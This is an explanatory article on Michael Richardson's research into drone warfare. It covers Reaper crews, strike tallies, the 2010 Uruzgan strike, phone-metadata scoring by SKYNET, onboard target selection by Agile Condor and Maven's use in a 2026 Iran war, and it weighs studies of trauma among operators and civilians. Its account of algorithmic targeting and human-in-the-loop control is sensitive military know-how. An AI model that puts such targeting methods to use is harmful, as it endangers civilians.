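# Michael Richardson on drone warfare, drone vision and remote violence

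## Richardson's work, the US drone campaigns and the study of drones

Michael Richardson is an associate professor of media at UNSW Sydney who studies war, surveillance and new technology. Since about 2018 his main subject has been the military drone, an aircraft with no one on board that a crew steers by radio and satellite. It carries cameras, other sensors and often missiles. The United States has fired missiles from drones since October 2001, first in Afghanistan and later in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Richardson studies what drones sense, how that sensing leads to killing, how it affects the people below and the operators, and how people far away learn of it.

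The word "drone" was in use before the weapon existed. In *The Testimony of Drones*, an essay for general readers, Richardson traces it to the Queen Bee, a remote-controlled plane that the British exhibited in London in 1935. US Navy observers took up the insect theme and called their own pilotless target planes drones. When Richardson writes about drones, he rarely means the aircraft alone. He uses "apparatus" or "assemblage" for the whole drone system, including the satellite links, software, crews, analysts, lawyers and commanders.

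### From torture to drones

Richardson's first book, *Gestures of Testimony* (2016), dealt with torture and trauma in literature. He recalls in the essay that he had not planned to write about drones but came to them through his research on torture. In his view, torture typified the violence of the war on terror under George W. Bush, as drones did under Barack Obama.

The Australian Research Council gave Richardson A$363,182 for a project on drones and witnessing that ran from 2019 to 2021, according to the UNSW staff profile *Associate Professor Michael Richardson*. UNSW's *Drone Witnessing* describes a plan to combine the reading of documents and artworks with field research into new kinds of testimony. Some of the fieldwork yielded little. At an Israeli arms fair in June 2019, Richardson found only small drones because the big manufacturers had stayed away. In a museum annex in Virginia,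 he found the first Predator to fire a missile in combat lying on a trolley without its wings. He mostly interprets material that other people have gathered or forced into public view, such as survivor interviews, military transcripts, press investigations and released video.

UNSW's list of Richardson's publications shows how his interest in drones grew. "Drone Capitalism" and "Drone's-Eye View" appeared in 2018, and "Predictive Killing", on algorithms in drone war, in 2019. Two pieces from 2020 dealt with video games and with the spread of military habits into everyday life. "Drone Power" and "How to Witness a Drone Strike" followed in 2022. "Drone Power" covers war alongside conservation, aid work and policing, while "How to Witness a Drone Strike" repeatedly returns to a US strike in Kabul in August 2021. "Drone Trauma" appeared in 2023, along with an article on Airwars, a British group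 that records civilian harm from air strikes.

Much of this fed into Richardson's book *Nonhuman Witnessing* (2024). He says the book began, if anywhere, when Jonas Bens asked him in Berlin whether drones might become nonhuman witnesses. His answer is yes, and he extends it to algorithms, nuclear test sites and damaged landscapes. The first chapter is about drones.

Since the book, Richardson has spoken more about artificial intelligence. In his 2024 festival talk *Military AI is Even Worse Than You Think*, he criticised software that recommends targets, including the Israeli systems Lavender and Gospel, and called for collective resistance to it. He chaired the UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Dark Technologies*, a writers' festival panel on technology, conflict and surveillance, and discussed cameras and AI as witnesses on the podcast Policy Prompt. The 2024 journal article "Where are the pandemic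 drones?" is about the failure of drones as a remedy for Covid-19. According to his profile at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decisions, his current work connects automation and military technology to the climate crisis.

### How a crew flies a Reaper

Most of these writings centre on the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper. Each flight needs two crews, an arrangement that the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020) calls "remote split operations". A team at an airfield near the war zone handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link. Between the two, a crew in the United States flies the aircraft by satellite. This crew has a pilot, a sensor operator and, when needed, a mission coordinator. The Air Force likes the arrangement because it can send fewer people abroad and control many flights from one place.

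A ball under the Reaper's nose holds an infrared camera, a daylight television camera, a low-light camera, and a laser that marks a target for a missile to follow. The aircraft can carry four Hellfire missiles as well as guided bombs.

Many people besides the crew watch a drone's video. In February 2010, for example, a Predator followed a convoy through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan. Its video travelled by satellite to Ramstein Air Base in Germany and then, as Richardson recounts, by optical fibre under the Atlantic to Creech Air Force Base outside Las Vegas. From there it went to image analysts in Florida, whom the military calls screeners, and to command posts elsewhere, while a server stored a copy. Crew, screeners and commanders argued by radio and text chat over what the video showed. The US special forces unit on the ground nearby never received it because the local communications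 network was too weak.

According to Richardson's essay, a major mission can occupy more than seventy analysts. Military lawyers are also involved in the process that leads to a strike. The signal takes about two seconds to arrive, so everyone watching sees events slightly after they happen.

### The campaigns and the counts

The United States carried out its first drone strikes in Afghanistan in 2001 and killed suspected al-Qaeda members with a drone in Yemen in 2002. The CIA began its strikes on Pakistan's border region in 2004, and they peaked in 2010. Drone strikes in Somalia followed in 2011. The US government disclosed little about these campaigns, and most counts of the strikes came from outsiders.

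The totals Richardson uses come from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a newsroom in London. According to the Bureau's *About the Drones team*, its reporters released a database for Pakistan in 2011, compiled from thousands of news reports, government papers and interviews. They added Yemen and Somalia in 2012 and Afghanistan in 2015. When the project ended in 2020, the totals were as follows.

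| Country | Strikes (minimum) | People killed | Civilians among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan (from 2015) | 13,072 | 4,126–10,076 | 300–909 |
| Pakistan | 430 | 2,515–4,026 | 424–969 |
| Yemen | 336 | 1,020–1,389 | 174–225 |
| Somalia | 202 | 1,197–1,410 | 12–97 |
| All four | 14,040 | 8,858–16,901 | 910–2,200 |

Richardson has cited at least 13,500 drone strikes in Afghanistan and Pakistan. This matches the sum of the table's first two rows, but the Afghan row also includes bombs dropped by crewed jets. The database behind that row covers "US air and drone attacks", according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Changes to how the Bureau calculates Afghan drone and air strike data* (2016). One of its sources, a monthly Air Force data sheet described in the Bureau's *Our methodology*, summarises air operations in general.

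It is hard to say how far this inflates the figure. Drones made about one in five air strikes in Afghanistan in 2012, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Who is dying in Afghanistan's 1,000-plus drone strikes* (2014). Their share probably grew as most other aircraft were withdrawn, so dividing by five would also be wrong. The figure also misses earlier strikes, because the Afghan row starts in 2015 and leaves out more than thirteen years of war. For part of that gap, Ross and Woods (2012) obtained military data on drone strikes alone, which show 1,168 in Afghanistan, Libya and Iraq over five years, most of them American and some British. Richardson's wording goes beyond the records, which show more than 13,500 US air strikes, an unknown share of them by drones.

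The death tolls are even less certain, as the wide ranges suggest. In Yemen, people on the ground attributed some strikes to the United States that did not appear in the US military command's reports. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism notes that these were either CIA attacks or strikes by the Saudi-led coalition, which had been bombing Yemen since 2015. The White House published its own casualty figures in 2016, but the government became more secretive again under Donald Trump. Early in his first term, it launched 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia, according to the Bureau's *Shadow Wars*.

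US strikes continued after the counting stopped. On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the Afghan war, a Reaper drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, including seven children. The Pentagon first defended the strike, then admitted it was a mistake. In July 2022 a drone killed the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri in the same city. In the spring of 2025 the United States bombed the Houthi movement in Yemen for about seven weeks, using jets and ships as well as drones. It also sharply increased its air strikes in Somalia that year.

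The totals also do not separate personality strikes from signature strikes, a distinction that matters to Richardson. In a personality strike, the military attacks a specific, identified person. In a signature strike, it attacks people because their movements, calls or meetings form a pattern it judges threatening, and it may not know their names. Richardson writes that signature strikes make up most US drone operations, but he gives no count, and the government has not published the breakdown needed to check this. If he is right, many of the dead in the table were unknown to the people who killed them, which would partly explain why the estimates of civilian deaths vary so much.

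### Precision, vision and mediation

Defenders of drones compare them with the alternatives. A Reaper can circle for hours while its crew waits for children to leave a courtyard, whereas a jet has minutes and a ground raid puts soldiers and bystanders in a firefight. The Air Force credits the Reaper's Hellfire missiles with "highly accurate, low-collateral damage" effects. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that if a mission is justified and a drone can do it equally well, a commander has a duty not to risk a pilot. Some casualty figures seem to support the defenders. United Nations monitors identified 16 civilian deaths from drone strikes in Afghanistan in 2012, though they warned that such figures might be too low. But a 2013 study of classified military data, reported by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, found that drone strikes in Afghanistan were significantly more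 likely to kill non-combatants than strikes by other aircraft. The study covers one country, and drones and jets may have flown different kinds of mission, but it is evidence against any simple claim that drones are safer for civilians. Part of the difficulty is that "precise" can mean either that a missile lands where it was aimed or that the crew chose the right person. In Kabul the missile hit the car the crew had aimed at, but the driver, Zamairi Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

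Several scholars took up that second kind of error by studying the drone as a way of seeing. The geographer Derek Gregory argued that video brought crews in Nevada close to the American troops they were protecting, while Afghans on the same screen remained strangers, and often suspects. On this account a sharper camera would not have helped much, because the fault lay in how people had learned to read the picture. Roger Stahl, who studies war and media, argued that when news programmes show strike footage, viewers at home see the war through the weapon's camera and lose sight of the people who live under it. Lisa Parks has examined how television and satellite images after 2001 taught the public to look at the world from above, and what it means to control the space overhead. Caren Kaplan has written the longer history of aerial views, which were never as complete or neutral as their users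 supposed. Parks and Kaplan also edited a 2017 collection on drone warfare, from which Richardson quotes the remark that drones "are loaded with certain assumptions and ideologies".

Richardson builds on these critics but thinks analysis should start before the image. Before anyone sees a picture, a sensor has turned heat into numbers and software has turned the numbers into a display. Other equipment may have collected signals from nearby phones. "Violence registers as datalogical and informational before it is kinetic and lethal," Richardson writes. He means that people become data, and the data mark them as threats, before a missile hits them. He calls processing that does harm in this way violent mediation. His view is close to that of Parks, who also treats media as making things happen and not just depicting them. The larger disagreement is over the word "violence". Richardson defines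 it as purposive harm to people, animals, environments and the relations between them, including harm that works through technology or institutions. A reader who reserves the word for physical injury could accept all his facts about sensors and databases and still call the sorting of data a preparation for violence. Strike records cannot settle this disagreement, though they can show how often the sorting went wrong.

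### Four terms

Richardson's argument depends on four ordinary-sounding words that he uses in particular ways.

Mediation is the process that turns something in the world into a signal, a piece of data or an image that others can act on. A baby monitor, for example, turns a cry in one room into a sound in another that a parent can respond to. Richardson extends the idea as far as the air that carries a speaker's voice to a listener.

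Affect is felt bodily intensity that arises before or alongside thought. When the phone rings at three in the morning, a person's stomach lurches before they wonder who is calling. Richardson takes his version of the concept from the philosopher Brian Massumi, who places affect in the relation between a body and its surroundings, not only inside a person. This makes the concept useful for describing what the sound of a circling drone does to people who have seen no missile.

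Witnessing means registering an event in a way that creates a responsibility to respond to it. A woman who sees a car knock down a cyclist becomes a witness even if she doesn't want to, and if she drives on, she fails to meet that responsibility. This responsibility distinguishes witnessing from merely seeing. It need not involve the courts. In UNSW's *To navigate the modern world, we need to redefine what it means* (2024), Richardson ties new ideas of witnessing to justice in politics and ethics, "not necessarily in a legal sense".

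A woman who sees a car crash has witnessed it, even if she says nothing. She gives testimony when she later tells the police what she saw. Richardson thinks that a camera on a nearby shop that recorded the crash also witnessed it, and he would make the same case for the dent in the car. Most people would say that the camera could supply evidence but had witnessed nothing.

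## How a drone's sensors turn people into targets

The best case for armed drones starts with the crew's ability to watch a place for much longer than a fighter pilot can. A Predator crew can follow one truck all morning, ask image analysts what they see and wait for a lawyer's opinion. The crew is also in no danger, so it has less reason than a soldier under fire to shoot first. Richardson (2022), in *How to witness a drone strike*, quotes the legal scholar Jens Ohlin, who says remote weapons allow "ever more discriminating force" even as their operators move further away. Derek Gregory reports in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* that a senior US military lawyer expected the clear pictures and stored video to give legal rules more force, because commanders could check afterwards what crews had done.

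The killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020 comes close to this ideal, whatever one thinks of its legality. Enemark (2023), in *Moralities of Drone Violence*, recounts that American intelligence officials learned secret details of his visit to Iraq, which let the military position a Reaper in time. Two missiles hit his vehicle on a quiet road near Baghdad airport, killing him and nine other people, all Iranian officers or members of an Iraqi militia force. The crew knew from the intelligence who their target was and needed the camera mainly to find his car.

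Afghanistan was a harder test of drone vision because crews often had to work out from the video who was below the drone. According to figures on Geographical Imaginations, drones released only 5 to 6 per cent of the weapons that coalition aircraft used there from 2009 to 2011, though they routinely supplied pictures for strikes by other aircraft. One study, probably the 2013 study reported by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, found that drone strikes were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than strikes by conventional aircraft.

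### From heat to crosshairs

Gregory's explanation is that drone video gives its viewers a hunter's closeness to the ground. In a phrase Richardson quotes, it favours "the view of the hunter-killer". Antoine Bousquet, who studies the history of war and science, places this in a longer history of armies combining perception and destruction. He calls the result the "martial gaze", which for him includes maps and every kind of sensor as well as eyesight.

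Richardson argues that the harm starts earlier, with violent mediation, which harms things by cutting them out, sorting them or marking them as targets. This category is very broad and includes mugshots, colonial land registers and pesticides.

In a drone, sensing leads to imaging and then to targeting. A lens focuses infrared radiation onto a grid of tiny heat detectors, one for each pixel. A person appears as a warm patch, with no visible face or clothing colour. Software turns the readings into a picture, which loses detail as it crosses networks with limited bandwidth. An operator then targets a cluster of pixels. Richardson argues that the military tended to read such a poor picture as a sign of threat, though it might have made crews more cautious.

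Richardson's idea works best where no camera is involved, as with the kill box. This is a block of space, drawn on a map grid for a limited time, in which commanders have authorised deadly force in advance. Richardson says the first one, in the 1991 Gulf War, was as big as New York City. Drawing the box changes the situation of everyone inside it, even if nobody fires. A heat sensor is a weaker example because the same camera can find a lost walker at night, so the harm seems to depend on who acts on the readings and why. Richardson partly concedes this, since he calls mediation in general ambivalent and ties the violent kind to human desires to control and kill.

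### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

Richardson opens *Nonhuman Witnessing* with a strike that can be used to check the theory, because the military's report on it ran to more than two thousand pages and included a transcript of what the drone crew said. On 21 February 2010, US special forces and Afghan troops were near the village of Khod, in Uruzgan, for an operation against a local Taliban leader. A few miles away, three vehicles were carrying more than thirty civilians over the mountains. Most were Hazaras, a minority whom the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety. Some were going to medical appointments, and others hoped to find work in Iran.

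A Predator crew in Nevada followed the vehicles for more than three hours. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, Gregory's reconstruction on Geographical Imaginations, shows how the description of the passengers changed as people passed it on. At 5.36 a.m. the screeners in Florida typed that they could see at least one child. The sensor operator swore and doubted that children would be out at that hour. Two minutes later the screeners reported two children, and the pilot told the air controller at Khod about "two possible children". Around 7.30 the controller asked whether this meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed that they were about twelve, without asking the screeners, who then revised their count to one adolescent. The controller answered that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

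The crew took almost everything else as a sign of a threat too. When the passengers stopped to pray, the sensor operator took it as a sign of the Taliban. Then two jets roared overhead and the convoy turned west, away from Khod. The crew and the controller wondered whether it was circling round to attack from the side. The screeners wrote that the vehicles appeared to be leaving and were too far from the troops to be flanking them, but Geographical Imaginations notes that this assessment never reached the controller. During a long repair stop soon afterwards, the crew saw no rifles and supposed the men had left them in the vehicles.

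Shortly after nine, two Kiowa helicopters fired Hellfire missiles at the first and third vehicles. According to Richardson, the drone's laser guided the missiles, and the military had called in helicopters because the Predator had only one missile left. He reports that the Pentagon counted sixteen dead and the villagers counted twenty-three. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan later put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured in *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), and the army made 23 compensation payments to families of the dead.

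### Sensors, crew or command

Poor pictures explain part of what happened. The screeners were trained analysts who doubted the flanking story, yet at one point they counted 21 men, two possible children and no women, although there were women in the vehicles. Better images might not have been enough. Richardson writes that the women and children became visible in colour video that the crew switched to after the strike, but Gregory writes on Geographical Imaginations that the sensor operator switched to colour as the sun came up, well before the strike.

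The crew's expectations did more damage. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the army's investigation, found that the crew wanted to use force and that this had skewed its reports. According to Type Investigations (2013), Air Force general Robert Otto blamed "faulty communications" that had turned adolescents into "military aged males". The crew's commanding officer objected that the controller at Khod had leaned towards a strike before the crew did. Gregory thinks both sides were partly right. Soldiers on the ground and the crew of another aircraft had begun to treat the convoy as a threat, and the Predator crew strengthened that belief.

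Officers in the command posts missed the last chance to prevent the strike. The special forces headquarters at Kandahar had left an inexperienced captain in charge overnight while all three more senior officers slept. Soon after eight, a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, looked at the video and asked how far the convoy was from the troops. It was about eight miles away and moving further off. He saw no hostile intent and advised that there were not enough grounds for an air strike. His commander decided to have other helicopters stop the vehicles so that troops could search them. Geographical Imaginations recounts that the ground commander at Khod knew nothing of this plan. He believed the Taliban were surrounding him and cleared the attack on his own authority.

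General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four army officers and admonished two more. A reprimand usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). McHale could not recommend discipline for the Air Force crew, so he called for a separate Air Force inquiry. He also criticised the special operations headquarters for refusing at first to report that civilians had probably died. Drone video had shown women and children at the scene, the military newspaper Stars and Stripes reported.

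More legal review might not have helped. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, argues from the same transcripts that the personnel had already decided they wanted a strike and then looked for what the rules required: weapons, "military-aged males" and a movement they could call flanking. In his view, the checklist drew their attention to grounds for firing, and they never seriously considered that the passengers might be ordinary travellers. He does not accuse them of knowing that the passengers were civilians. Cowan is a counterexample because he applied the rules and advised against a strike, though even he later told investigators that the convoy had met the definition of an imminent threat "at all times". Holder acknowledges that he studied a single case and had no comparable data.

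Violent mediation describes well how "children" became "possible children" and then an adolescent who might be dangerous. It explains less well why the helicopters fired. Richardson writes that the debate moved "ever more inexorably" towards violence, but an officer at Kandahar told investigators that his headquarters would have stopped the attack had it known, so one message could have saved the convoy.

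### Wider cameras

One drone operator compared the camera's view to looking through a soda straw. A crew that zooms in on a truck loses sight of the area around it. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried to solve this with cameras that film a whole district at once. Its ARGUS-IS system combined 368 sensors into a 1.8-billion-pixel camera. From 20,000 feet, it could cover up to ten square miles, with each pixel showing six inches of ground. Richardson describes how analysts were supposed to open video windows anywhere in the picture, track vehicles and compare the scene with earlier recordings.

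He puts the output at up to a billion gigabytes a day, which looks far too high. Even uncompressed, at three bytes per pixel and thirty full-colour frames a second, 1.8 billion pixels would produce about 14 million gigabytes a day. His conclusion still holds, because a drone's satellite link could not carry that much either.

Richardson goes too far when he writes that this capacity was never realised in practice. In 2011 the Air Force took a wide-area filming system called Gorgon Stare to Afghanistan, mounted on Reapers. The Air Force's own testers had judged an early version unfit for operations, but a later version, ready in 2014, used ARGUS technology. Gorgon Stare eased the bandwidth problem by sending users selected windows from the larger picture, rather than the live view of everything that promoters of wide-area filming had advertised.

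A wider view also does little to show who someone is. At six inches per pixel, an adult's shoulders span about three pixels from above, enough to show that someone has left a car but not to tell a boy from a small man. In Uruzgan, a wider view might have made the convoy's route clearer, but the maps at Kandahar already showed the vehicles moving away from Khod. Colonel Gus Benton, who pressed for a strike from another headquarters, thought they were approaching it because he had missed the direction marker in the corner of the video.

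### Scoring people by their phones

A signature strike can begin with phone metadata, without a picture of anyone. The metadata shows when a phone made a call or sent a text and which mast it used, but not what anyone said. Richardson writes that drones collected some of this metadata with an eavesdropping system called GILGAMESH, and that software called SKYNET searched it for patterns that might indicate a threat.

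SKYNET used a random forest, a common machine-learning method that builds many decision trees from past examples. Each tree is a series of questions, such as whether a phone often travels at night, that ends in a yes or a no. A person's score is the share of trees that end in yes. The method assumes that each phone stands for one person, but people in the region share phones and swap SIM cards. A man's contacts can also mislead because, as Richardson points out, the same person may be a village elder in one setting and a warlord in another.

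The programme became public in 2015, when The Intercept published National Security Agency slides that Edward Snowden had leaked. The slides described a search for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. One of the highest scorers was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job involved travelling to interview militants. At one setting, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of people, which would be about 99,000 of 55 million phone users.

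The slides describe a way to find people for analysts to examine. They do not show that a score ever led to a strike, and the US government has not disclosed a case in which SKYNET picked a target. Richardson nonetheless attributes the 2021 Kabul strike to random forest analysis, but the book he cites, by the geographer Louise Amoore, was published the year before the strike.

Richardson's argument about pre-emption does not depend on that claim. Pre-emption means acting now against a threat that is predicted but has not occurred. Most predictions can fail visibly, as when a forecaster predicts rain and the day stays dry. But if the military kills a man for what he might do, no attack follows, whether or not he was planning one. Richardson concludes that the deaths become proof that the system works. That is a real danger wherever nobody investigates, though an investigation can bring mistakes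 to light. In Uruzgan, survivors and investigators established who the dead were.

### Agile Condor

When a camera records more than a satellite link can carry, a computer on the aircraft can select what to send. Agile Condor, a pod made by the American company SRC, does this. It hangs under a Reaper's wing in place of one Hellfire missile and searches video, infrared and radar images for possible targets. It sends people only the images it rates as valuable enough. Some versions use chips modelled loosely on the brain, whose artificial neurons work only when a signal arrives, which saves power.

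In papers published between 2015 and 2020, the developers report recognition accuracy above 90 per cent. Richardson points out that some of the test data were 1995 radar images of military targets, far coarser than current radar images. High accuracy on such images is weak evidence that the pod could tell a family from a group of fighters.

SRC promises much more in a two-minute promotional video. In it, a Reaper flies over a city at night and detects a man with a rocket launcher near a convoy. The system matches his face with 98 per cent confidence, the convoy changes course, and helicopters are sent to arrest him. The technical papers do not mention face recognition. Richardson concedes that outsiders cannot know how the pod would perform in battle, what data it would learn from or how anyone would check its choices.

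Richardson nevertheless argues that such systems produce targets as well as finding them, because analysts see only what the software has already marked as important. "Produce" may be too strong, since the pod cannot order a strike, but it could certainly hide things from analysts. In Uruzgan, the screeners could question the crew's story because they were watching the same video. An analyst who received only selected images would have less evidence for challenging the crew.

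### People in the loop

Military planners describe human control by a person's place in the "loop" that runs from sensing to firing. Someone in the loop decides on each attack, while someone on the loop supervises and can step in. If the person is off the loop, the system runs without direct oversight. Richardson thinks these distinctions help the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, but he doubts that keeping a person in the loop solves the problem, because machines have already shaped the decision by the time the person makes it.

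The Uruzgan strike only partly supports Richardson's argument. Many people were in the loop, and they made the fatal mistakes without any targeting algorithm. People also came closest to preventing the strike. The screeners and the lawyer had doubts, but those doubts did not reach the man who gave the order. A human check of this kind works only if the people with doubts can reach whoever authorises the attack in time.

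Newer systems leave less time to assess each target. Richardson suspects that the Uruzgan video helped train image-recognition software for Maven, a Pentagon project with Google that has since grown into a targeting system supplied by Palantir. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

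## The psychological harm to operators and to people living under drones

Drone crews kill people thousands of miles away and often watch them die. People living under the drones may hear them overhead for years. Writers disagree about who suffers from this and how badly. Some think that distance and screens make killing easy, as in a video game. Others think that long, close watching harms the crews psychologically. In his later work, Richardson sides with those who consider the fear of people on the ground the gravest harm and the least studied. These views can all be partly true, since a pilot may find it easy to fire and still have nightmares about it later.

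### The video-game comparison

In 2010 Philip Alston, the United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, warned that operators so far from the battlefield might develop a "Playstation" mentality. Cole, Dobbing and Hailwood wrote in a campaign report that year that crews saw "mere blips on screens". The political scientist Alex Edney-Browne, who quotes both in *Drone Personnel* (2017), thinks they misjudge how screens affect people. She offers two explanations, which she calls speculative, for the distress that former crew members describe. Crews can come to feel for a man they watch through a camera. Operators may also stop feeling a clear boundary between their own bodies and the equipment, which is disturbing when the equipment kills.

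The Uruzgan crew did not obviously grow more sympathetic to the people it followed. *Drones and Video Games*, published by E-International Relations, explains this case better. It argues that drone video does create attachment, but of a kind that helps crews kill, because they learn to look for whatever matters to the task.

Richardson's chapter "Of Games and Drones" appeared in a 2020 collection on remote warfare. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Remote Warfare*, he accepts that the extent of post-traumatic stress among drone crews is disputed, but sees "little doubt" that the work harms them psychologically, socially and in their family lives. He objects to the language of gaming because it makes that harm hard for crews to describe.

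Richardson makes the case through two games that criticise drone war. In *Killbox*, one player flies the drone while the other moves about on the ground. *Unmanned* follows an operator through an ordinary day that includes playing a shooting game with his son. The games suggest what the work might feel like, but they cannot show how many operators feel that way.

### What the surveys of crews found

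In post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), memories of a terrible event keep intruding, the person avoids reminders of it, and the body stays on alert. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, looked for it among Predator and Reaper operators based in the United States. Commanders emailed the operators a link to an anonymous questionnaire, and 1,084, or 49 per cent, took part. They rated from one to five how much each of 17 symptoms had bothered them in the past month. To meet the criteria for PTSD, a person needed at least one intrusive symptom, three of avoidance and two of being on edge, all of at least moderate strength.

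Forty-seven of the drone operators surveyed, or 4.3 per cent, reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. The researchers compared this with 10 to 18 per cent among troops returning from deployment. They also cite a yearly rate of about 3.5 per cent among American adults, which is close to the operators' rate, although the two figures come from different measures. Air Force medical records showed a rate below 1 per cent among operators. Crews may have reported symptoms on an anonymous form that they kept from a military doctor, or the questionnaire may have counted people whom a doctor would not diagnose.

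Operators who worked more than fifty hours a week, or had spent more than two years in the job, were more likely to meet the criteria. Together these factors explained only about 3 per cent of the variation. In the special operations command, 27 per cent of operators replied to the survey, compared with 57 per cent in the main combat command. If crews in special operations saw more killing, the survey may have missed some of the worst cases.

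In 2019 Chappelle's team published a survey of 715 crew members, of whom 6.2 per cent met the criteria. The survey covered only people who had watched at least one traumatic event, so the higher rate does not show that the problem was growing. Its more useful finding was that symptoms were more common among those who had seen bystanders die or felt partly to blame for their deaths. Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues also discuss this finding in *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*.

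In the largest study, however, drone operators were less likely than other soldiers to be diagnosed with PTSD. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, used the medical and service records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, including 2,856 drone operators. Doctors had diagnosed PTSD in 3.26 per cent of the operators and 6.87 per cent of the others. The operators were younger and had seen less combat, but their risk of diagnosis was still 34 per cent lower after the researchers adjusted for these and other differences.

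That result is good evidence that drone work is less harmful to mental health than much other army service. It is weaker evidence about Reaper crews, because Army drones mostly flew lower and closer to the troops they supported, and because the records identify soldiers by occupation, not by whether they had fired a missile or watched someone die. The operators were also less likely to have taken a screening test. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, misreport the study's PTSD figure as 8.2 per cent. They may have confused it with the 8.2 per cent of Air Force drone operators who received any mental health diagnosis within two years.

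Together, the surveys give little support to the popular belief that drone crews have exceptionally high rates of PTSD. Norrholm and colleagues cite recent estimates of 4 to 6 per cent for American drone pilots. They also describe a study of Air Force records from 2003 to 2019 in which drone pilots had fewer mental health problems than people in most other Air Force jobs. Pilots of crewed aircraft did too, so pilots of both kinds may be hardier than their colleagues or less willing to report problems.

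### Moral injury

The political theorist Christian Enemark argues in *Drones, Risk and Moral Injury* that drone operators may suffer moral injury, the distress of having betrayed one's own standards of right conduct. An operator can still judge a strike wrong after lawyers and commanders have approved it. Questionnaires about fear may miss this distress, since the operator was never in danger. If Enemark is right, crews face a risk that defenders of drones leave out when they describe remote warfare as safe for one's own side.

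Norrholm and colleagues describe a Reaper sensor operator, whom they call Tom, who had watched one man for several weeks. Tom guided a missile onto the man's farmhouse and then saw a wounded figure run from the rubble with a motionless toddler over his shoulder. Tom later had nightmares, blamed himself and avoided birthday parties. He met the criteria for PTSD, but others with similar guilt might not. Their review also cites a study of 40 crew members, in which 30 per cent had some symptoms and none had probable PTSD.

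In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on about 370 active-duty personnel. They compared 16 kinds of event that crews had seen with scores on a moral injury questionnaire. Events that involved non-combatants, or for which the person felt responsible, had the strongest links to moral injury. People with supportive leaders felt less betrayed. The researchers give no rate of PTSD, and they warn that the people with the worst experiences may already have left the service.

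Guilt is also far from universal. Peter Lee, an ethicist who interviewed British Reaper crews, told Brookman-Byrne in *‘There is a spectrum of responses to killing far-off enemies’* (2020) that crews vary in how they respond to killing. Some American crew members report pride and satisfaction. Jevglevskaja and Galliott caution against broad claims about crews because so few operators have spoken publicly. The US defence act for fiscal 2026 ordered a study of crews' mental health, according to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, and that study may provide more evidence.

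The philosopher Grégoire Chamayou thinks attention to operators' suffering makes one-sided killing look heroic. Edney-Browne replies that operators' suffering is an argument against drones, because the military promised that drones would keep its people safe. Both have a point, but Chamayou's worry fits the research, because the US Air Force has surveyed its crews repeatedly since 2010 and there is nothing similar for the people they watched.

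### The sound over North Waziristan

The best-known account of life under drones is *Living Under Drones* (2012), by Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law. Over nine months, two teams travelled to Pakistan, and the researchers carried out more than 130 interviews with victims, witnesses and experts. By Stanford's count, they met more than 70 survivors of strikes or close relatives of the dead. Many lived in North Waziristan, the border district where the CIA then flew most of its drones, and travelled long distances at some risk to speak to the researchers.

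Drones flew over towns such as Mir Ali and Miranshah almost constantly. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Drones causing mass trauma among civilians,’ major study finds* (2012), a psychiatrist said that many of his patients had "anticipatory anxiety", a constant fear of attack. Other people described nightmares, fainting, lost appetite and running indoors when a drone appeared. People who heard a drone knew that a strike was possible, but not when it would come or whom it would hit.

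The fear changed how people lived. Some stayed away from funerals and from the councils where elders settle disputes, in case a crowd drew the attention of a drone crew. Some parents kept their children home from school. Neighbours and aid workers hesitated to help the wounded because a second missile had sometimes followed the first. Much of this caution was reasonable. In March 2011, for example, a strike on a meeting of tribal elders killed some forty people.

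The study had serious limits. Reprieve, a British charity, suggested the research, and its Pakistani partner helped find many of the interviewees. The universities say they designed the research and wrote the report independently, but interviewees found this way had probably suffered more than their neighbours. The researchers also did not take a random sample or compare the district with a similar place without drones. North Waziristan also had militants who killed civilians, and a Pakistani army fighting them. The interviews are strong evidence that drones frightened people and changed their habits, but they cannot show what share of the population was ill or how much of the illness drones caused.

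### Afghanistan, Yemen, Gaza and Ukraine

In 2017, Edney-Browne interviewed people in Afghanistan, residents of refugee camps in Greece and veterans of the US drone programme for her thesis, *The Drone Interface* (2020). In a 2019 article on the Afghan interviews, she describes people's fear of the sound of drones, their withdrawal from social gatherings and their sense of being recorded. She uses "self-objectification" to mean the habit of looking at oneself as an outside viewer might. For instance, a farmer carrying a spade might wonder whether it looks like a rifle from above.

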